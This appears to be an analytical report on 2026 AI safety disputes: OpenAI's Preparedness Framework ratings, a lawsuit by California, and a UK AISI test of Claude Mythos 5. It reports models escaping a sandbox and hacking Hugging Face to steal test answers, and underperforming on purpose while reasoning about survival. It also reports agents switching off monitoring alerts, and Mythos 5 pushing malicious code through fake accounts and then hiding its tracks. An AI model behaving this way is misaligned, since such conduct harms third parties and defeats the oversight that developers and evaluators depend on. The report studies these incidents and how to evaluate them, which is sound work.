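Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the non-profit watchdog behind the accusations, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. They may change the plan but must not violate it. This lets a state regulate a technology that developers understand better than its officials do. The drawback is that the developer also chooses the thresholds, tests and wording, and can write commitments so vague that they are hard to violate.

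### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first OpenAI model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model is High in this category if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

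OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. Its reasoning began with past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, all of which had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The company had a test associated with each skill:

- In professional capture-the-flag challenges, the model breaks into a program or server to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
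- In CVE-Bench, it finds and exploits real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code.
- In Cyber Range, it carries out a multi-step attack through a simulated network.

OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Cyber Range, for example, has no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and its networks contain less clutter than real ones. Every earlier model had failed at least one test, which ruled out a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was High and applied the safeguards against misuse, including automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions.

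OpenAI had judged that its previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and the new model scored 90. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, for a total of 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts. Chance could easily have produced a gap that small, but the gap on Cyber Range was much wider.

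### Scoring one success in 16

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. OpenAI gave a model 16 attempts at each scenario and recorded a pass if at least one succeeded. If a model succeeds on any single attempt with probability s, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − s)^16

A model with a 10 per cent success rate has a 0.9^16, or about 19 per cent, chance of failing all 16 attempts, so it passes about 81 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how many of the 15 scenarios a model would pass on average if it had the same success rate in all of them.

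| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing a scenario | Average number of scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 56% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 81% | 12.2 |
| 25% | 99% | 14.8 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 15.0 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 12 out of 15 does not by itself show whether its attacks succeed dependably or only occasionally. A model that succeeded in one attempt in ten at every scenario would typically match that score, and one that succeeded in one attempt in 20 would match its predecessor's. The real success rates must differ between scenarios, and some may be close to 100 per cent. OpenAI wrote that the model could "reliably" handle one scenario with an unstable connection to the machine under attack.

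A failed scenario is more informative. If a model's true success rate were above about 17 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing 16 times in a row. The rule therefore misses few capable models but raises many false alarms, which suits a company checking whether it can rule out an ability. It is a poor measure of consistency, the third skill on OpenAI's list. How much one success in 16 matters also depends on the target. An attacker can keep trying against an unmonitored system, but the first failed attempt may alert a well-run security team.

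The count also depends on which solutions qualify. In one of the three failed scenarios, the model had to avoid setting off too many alarms. It set them off, but then found a key in a log left by OpenAI's test equipment, used it to delete the alarms and completed the task. OpenAI closed this loophole and recorded a failure after the model tried similar tricks without success. That score is right if the test measures whether the model can complete the route the designers had in mind, but a count of 13 would be fairer if it measures whether the model can reach its target by any available route.

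Test results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, are hard to reconcile with an increase in ability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan, choose between branching paths and recover when something goes wrong. On Irregular's more self-contained challenges, it succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100, 80 and 53 per cent, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software.

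Both sets of results can be accurate, since the scenarios differed and Irregular's may have been harder. A score of zero on Irregular's scenarios makes it less likely that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but it does not make OpenAI's decision wrong, because the company had claimed only that it could not rule out that the model was High.

### The autonomy judgement

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had failed to act on the High rating, which the group did not dispute. The group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring a model rated High in cybersecurity to have further safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

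OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in the system card, saying it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards for internal use of a model only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", according to proxy evaluations and the judgement of the company's own experts. Proxy evaluations measure something that stands in for an ability nobody can yet measure directly.

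OpenAI's compliance depended heavily on this reading because, if the requirement applied, the company had not fully met it. OpenAI already monitored its staff's use of Codex models, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm as adequate safeguards for internal use would need to.

The same system card contains three judgements about abilities that OpenAI could not observe directly, and they do not follow one rule:

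| Ability | OpenAI's judgement | Further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI itself | The tests rule out High | Not required |
| Cybersecurity | The tests cannot rule out High | Required |
| Long-range autonomy | There is no evidence yet that the model has enough of it | Not required |

In assessing cybersecurity, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe, but in assessing autonomy it put the burden on the claim that the model was dangerous. Uncertainty therefore led to safeguards only for cybersecurity. Applying the cybersecurity standard to autonomy would have required tests that could rule the ability out. OpenAI said it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the autonomy standard, the lack of definitive evidence would have left the model below High for cybersecurity.

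Using two standards can be reasonable, because the threshold for acting, F/(F + M), depends on how bad a false alarm (F) and a miss (M) would be, and this can differ between safeguards. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the model had long-range autonomy, and that a proxy test gives a low score to 40 per cent of models that have the ability and 80 per cent of those that lack it. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which lowers the odds from 3:7 to 3:14, a probability of about 18 per cent. OpenAI should still add the safeguards if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, since the threshold is then 10 per cent, but it need not if a miss is only twice as bad, since the threshold is then 33 per cent.

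These numbers are invented, but an argument like this could have justified treating the two abilities differently. OpenAI would have had to explain why safeguards against a misbehaving model cost more than safeguards against misuse, or why leaving out the first kind would do less harm. Instead, it based its defense on what the framework had meant and what the tests had failed to show.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and its testers had to restart it. GPT-5.3-Codex also did no better than its predecessor on two OpenAI tests that used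 the company's own engineering problems. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A low score is weaker evidence if the model may be underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report the same behaviour on tests of autonomy, but it said that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy largely fits that description.

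OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, although this evidence doesn't show that it did. The accusation therefore depended on what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Midas Project's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which reading is right. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a court could treat a safety framework the same way to keep a developer from benefiting from its own poor drafting.

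Neither critic was neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Encode had helped draft SB 53 and that both groups had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI had in turn subpoenaed both groups' communications. It said it was looking for conflicts of interest related to its lawsuit against Elon Musk, while Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. This history explains the tone of the dispute but doesn't change what the framework says.

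OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Critical threshold

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

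In February the critics had argued from test scores, but now they had a real attack, which OpenAI did not deny. A successful break-in shows directly what a model can do, which no proxy test can. The dispute was now over whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that at that level it will "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

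A model meets the definition of Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, since they had worked through a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. He also saw how OpenAI might dispute this. The flaws may not have covered every severity level, and the definition might require something more serious, such as complete control of a computer's operating system. Two systems, OpenAI's own and Hugging Face's, are also not obviously "many".

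The second way fits the incident better, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials as well as an unknown flaw. Stealing credentials is a familiar method. The framework leaves OpenAI to decide whether the whole campaign was "entirely new" and whether Hugging Face was well defended. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

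OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

The attack also revived the argument about autonomy. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so even by its own interpretation the model needed the disputed safeguards if it also had long-range autonomy. Johnston said the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The attack's length alone does not quite prove his point. It lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In principle, it could have consisted of many short runs. But hundreds of agents that can coordinate for days without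 human direction pose much the same danger as one that works alone for days, and a framework that treated them differently would defeat the rule's purpose.

The incident is much weaker evidence about February. GPT-5.3-Codex was an older model, and its successors' abilities do not show that it had them too. OpenAI could have judged that model correctly while using a standard that would fail to catch the next one in time.

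By September OpenAI had rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and released it. The release did not automatically breach the framework, because the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The new rating also did not settle whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had already been Critical in July.

### The missing risk tiers

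The Midas Project's next accusation did not depend on interpreting test results. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised in this framework to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier.

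OpenAI then published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None contained a risk tier in any category. On 14 September the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

Anyone can check this accusation by reading the system cards, much as UN inspectors could check the width of an Iraqi missile with a tape measure. The February dispute was more like the argument over the missile's range, because experts had to work out what a model could do from imperfect tests. Checking for a tier has the weakness of any formal rule, since it shows whether OpenAI printed a number but not whether it tested carefully.

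OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of how it managed serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had assessed both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and it had not tried to hide Astra's cyber ability, since it rated the model as Critical.

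This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where the missing tier would probably have added little to the Critical rating. It works less well for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, so an assessment under it cannot replace the missing tier. The omission also came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally, but the Midas Project's complaint is that it was obliged to publish an assessment.

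Having two frameworks also makes it harder to tell which promises bind the company. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, Nolan called the same document a voluntary commitment, and Forlini described the Frontier Governance Framework as the legally binding one. If Nolan and Forlini are right, a court would find it harder to punish a breach of the Critical threshold than a missing tier, although the threshold matters far more to public safety.

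If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the fines could total $3 million at most.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month his office served OpenAI with a subpoena asking further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

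The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200), which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the title page nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53.

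The conduct Bonta alleges comes close to what SB 53 prohibits. He claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its public assurances about safeguards were misleading. Under SB 53, breaking a published safety framework is itself an offence. In this part of the complaint, Bonta instead uses the alleged breaches as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were untrue. The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a prosecutor rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaching SB 53.

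These laws let the state avoid most of the arguments between OpenAI and its critics. To win on misleading statements, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what the company did, but it does not have to prove that a model was High, Critical or capable of long-range autonomy. It also has to meet only the normal civil standard, the balance of probabilities.

Much of the alleged conduct concerns monitoring. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways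 its own researchers considered important. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In February OpenAI had cited its monitoring as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. The later disclosures make a clean monitoring record weaker evidence of good behaviour, though they do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex interfered with its monitors.

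OpenAI also supplied the state's most striking figure. It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. An agent can escape control without breaking into anything, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents were serious without details. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details and of answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages.

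OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. He also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. Those admissions support the argument that such escapes are hard to prevent, but they do little to rebut the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. If the whole industry knew that containment was unreliable, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about promising it.

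OpenAI has a better reply on disclosure. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It had also called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state drew part of its case from the company's disclosures. If admitting an incident mainly gives prosecutors evidence, other developers may look for fewer incidents. A court could reduce that danger by penalising false assurances more heavily than honest reports of failure.

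The state wants the court to order OpenAI to make its testing safe, give up profits it gained through the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint names two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting every customer misled by a false assurance could produce a far larger sum. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either figure. SB 53 penalizes a developer for departing from its own rules, but a judge in this case could impose new ones.

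On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's value to society, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI can answer that developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and that removing a model's safeguards is often the only way to find out what it can do. The state in effect replies that such tests then need much stronger containment.

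As of late November, no court had ruled on any of these claims. The case could end without a ruling on whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards in February or whether OpenAI had to publish the missing risk tiers.

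## The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The test's designers had meant to confine it to simulated networks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the model, offers it only to approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. AISI and Anthropic largely agree about what Mythos 5 did, unlike OpenAI and its critics in California, who disagreed about what OpenAI's rules required. It is less clear whether the model knowingly attacked a real person or acted as if that person were part of the exercise.

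### Test conditions

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into to retrieve hidden data. AISI gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was tested, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

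In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

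AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are unreliable estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left behind.

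AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. A week before the discovery, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it had some warning that models would look for unintended routes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

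With the filters switched off, the test measured what the model would attempt. In ordinary use, a filter might have blocked the same attempt. But the missing filters do not explain why the model chose a stranger as its target. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. The version that Anthropic's approved customers use may be closer to those configurations, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 ships without the classifiers built into Fable 5, the company's generally available version.

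### A real target or part of the exercise

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. In August, AISI said it could not be certain to what extent the model believed this.

The attack itself does little to settle the question, because a model would have reason to create fake accounts and cover its tracks whether it was deceiving a real maintainer or doing an exercise with a simulated one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

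A mistake by the model was less excusable here than in some similar cases. Anthropic studied separate incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because of a misconfiguration, although their instructions had described a simulation without internet access. In AISI's test the internet access was deliberate, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out.

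If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. AISI could test this by running the scenario again with different information.

### Replaying the attack

AISI summarised the results in a blog post on 23 October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026).

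A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks its software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

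Starting from each version of the summary, they let the model continue the task in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test in others. The continued tasks lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator invented the responses to the model's actions. They ran the continued task 25 times at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 added statements, or 225 runs per model.

The added statements changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The true rate could still be below 100 per cent, but if it were below about 89 per cent, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent.

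The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They found it concerning that the model ever ignored the instruction. The drop from 25 runs to 3 is at least as informative, because it suggests that an explicit prohibition influenced Mythos 5 far more than facts from which it could have inferred that the attack was wrong. In July nobody had given it an explicit rule about using the internet.

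Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. They judged 15 kinds of reason clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 gave more of these than any other model they compared. The most common, which they list at 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file does not help distinguish a real maintainer from an invented one. In other responses Mythos 5 cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

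All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish a task. They had no detailed information about Anthropic's training and acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

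The question "Did it know?" may also assume too much, because only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### What a replay can establish

A replay lets researchers repeat a one-time event and change one part of it at a time, which seismologists cannot do with the 2020 tremor near Lop Nor. Because AISI changed only the summary, it could conclude that the added facts had little effect on the attack and the prohibition had a large effect. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, other AISI researchers complained in 2025 that many tests for AI misbehaviour relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. The same complaint would have applied to the July transcript alone.

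A replay cannot show what the model took the maintainer to be in July. The edited summary differs from the original even with no statements added. Asking the model a direct question also differs from giving it a long task, because a model might answer the question correctly when asked but never consider it while working.

The replay was a simulation, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was right, although the same claim had been wrong in July. The added statements about the real internet were false. The researchers therefore had to judge the model's reasons as well as its conclusion.

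Every model started from a summary of work that Mythos 5 had done, which also complicates comparisons between models. A model that takes over a half-finished attack may carry on with a plan it would not have formed itself. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that continuing would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

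### One hundred new scenarios

To test whether models would start such an attack themselves, the researchers generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each named a legitimate target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

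| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
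| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in the first experiment, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to fail. It often continued the attack in the replay, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation, and it might attack more in an easier scenario. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay either. Even so, a model with a true attack rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no attacks in 300 independent runs, and these runs may not have been fully independent because each scenario was repeated three times. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text before they were due to end.

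Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Neither trend necessarily reflects a change in how the models would behave in real use, because they may have recognised the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's software relied on a few fixed signals to recognise a test, but an AI model can use almost any clue it finds. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

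A model may attack during a test only because it suspects that its surroundings are artificial and nobody can be hurt, which makes a bad result harder to interpret. A good result is also harder to interpret if the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct, since it may have behaved well only for that reason.

GPT-6 Astra's bad result, a 32 per cent attack rate, may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. In 89 per cent of its runs, its output correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated. The researchers reply that the attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

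They also recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. The July incident supports them, because Mythos 5 said this about real people. OpenAI has found that 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, which was real work, contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol called its results fabricated in 24 per cent of AISI's simulated runs. If we treat the two figures as comparable, which they are only roughly, the statement has a likelihood ratio of

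24 / 0.76 ≈ 32

This is fairly strong evidence of a simulation if tests and real work are equally common. But if only one session in 1,000 is a test, the odds of a simulation rise from 1:999 to about 32:999, a probability of roughly 3 per cent. A monitoring system that excused harmful actions whenever a model called them simulated would then nearly always be excusing real ones.

The later Claude models show the problem with good results. They suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises such a test, which it does in a fraction r of runs, and attacks at a rate h otherwise. The measured rate is then

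measured attack rate = (1 − r) × h

If a later model still had Mythos 5's rate of about 60 per cent, r would have to be 1 − 1/60, or about 98 per cent, for recognition alone to lower the measured rate to 1 per cent. To lower it to Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 per cent, r would have to be 99.5 per cent. Recognition would have to be almost perfect to explain the whole improvement, so some of the improvement is probably real.

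But nobody can measure r directly. Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted that the exercise was a test of its conduct in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may already have suspected a test without writing it down. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning models that more reliably act as their developers intend.

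### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, on the same day as AISI's. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings but wrote separate analyses, so Kumari's description of the work as a joint review, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, is inaccurate. Because of that contact, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two investigations with no contact, but stronger evidence than a single report.

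They agree that the attack was not a fluke. According to Kumari, Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its study of the separate, accidental incidents, also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards calling its targets simulated.

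Most of the other models often attacked in AISI's replay, which makes them look worse than they did in Anthropic's test, but the two organisations measured different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model started the attack. AISI started its replay at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and counted further preparation as continuing the attack. It is not surprising that more models would continue an attack than start one.

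Their statements about monitoring can also both be true, though they seem to conflict. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI warns that motivated reasoning can hide harmful actions from monitors, and cites Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5. That finding concerned a different incident, so it does not contradict Anthropic's view.

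The two organisations' figures for Mythos 5.1 differ far more. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that, in another Anthropic assessment, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for its predecessor. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rate fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The first fall is less than threefold and the second about two hundredfold. Differences in the scenarios, the definition of harm and the model's chance of recognising the test could each account for some of the gap. A developer that published only the 0.3 per cent figure would be reporting a real result but giving the public the wrong idea of how safe the model was.

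No court or regulator has ruled on the incident. AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model, so each has some interest in how people divide the blame. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

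## Outside evaluators at AI companies

An outside evaluator tests a model or checks a developer's claims without being part of the developer. METR, for example, is reviewing the transcripts of the Mythos 5 test and has six staff working inside Anthropic. In the California disputes, critics had to argue mostly from what OpenAI chose to publish. An outside evaluator could compare a company's claims with its internal records, if the company allows it.

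### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the disputed version of the model and permission to do more than ask it questions. METR grew out of ARC, a group that tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from that time that ARC could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out hidden abilities.

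Resolving disputes about what a model did also requires raw transcripts and enough time to read them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Even then there was too much to read, and the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

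Evaluators can consult internal records and staff to learn what the transcripts leave out. To review an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing company documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews matter because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

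Finally, the evaluator has to be free to publish. Otherwise the dispute is settled only for the company.

### Repeating a test, changing it and reviewing the reasoning

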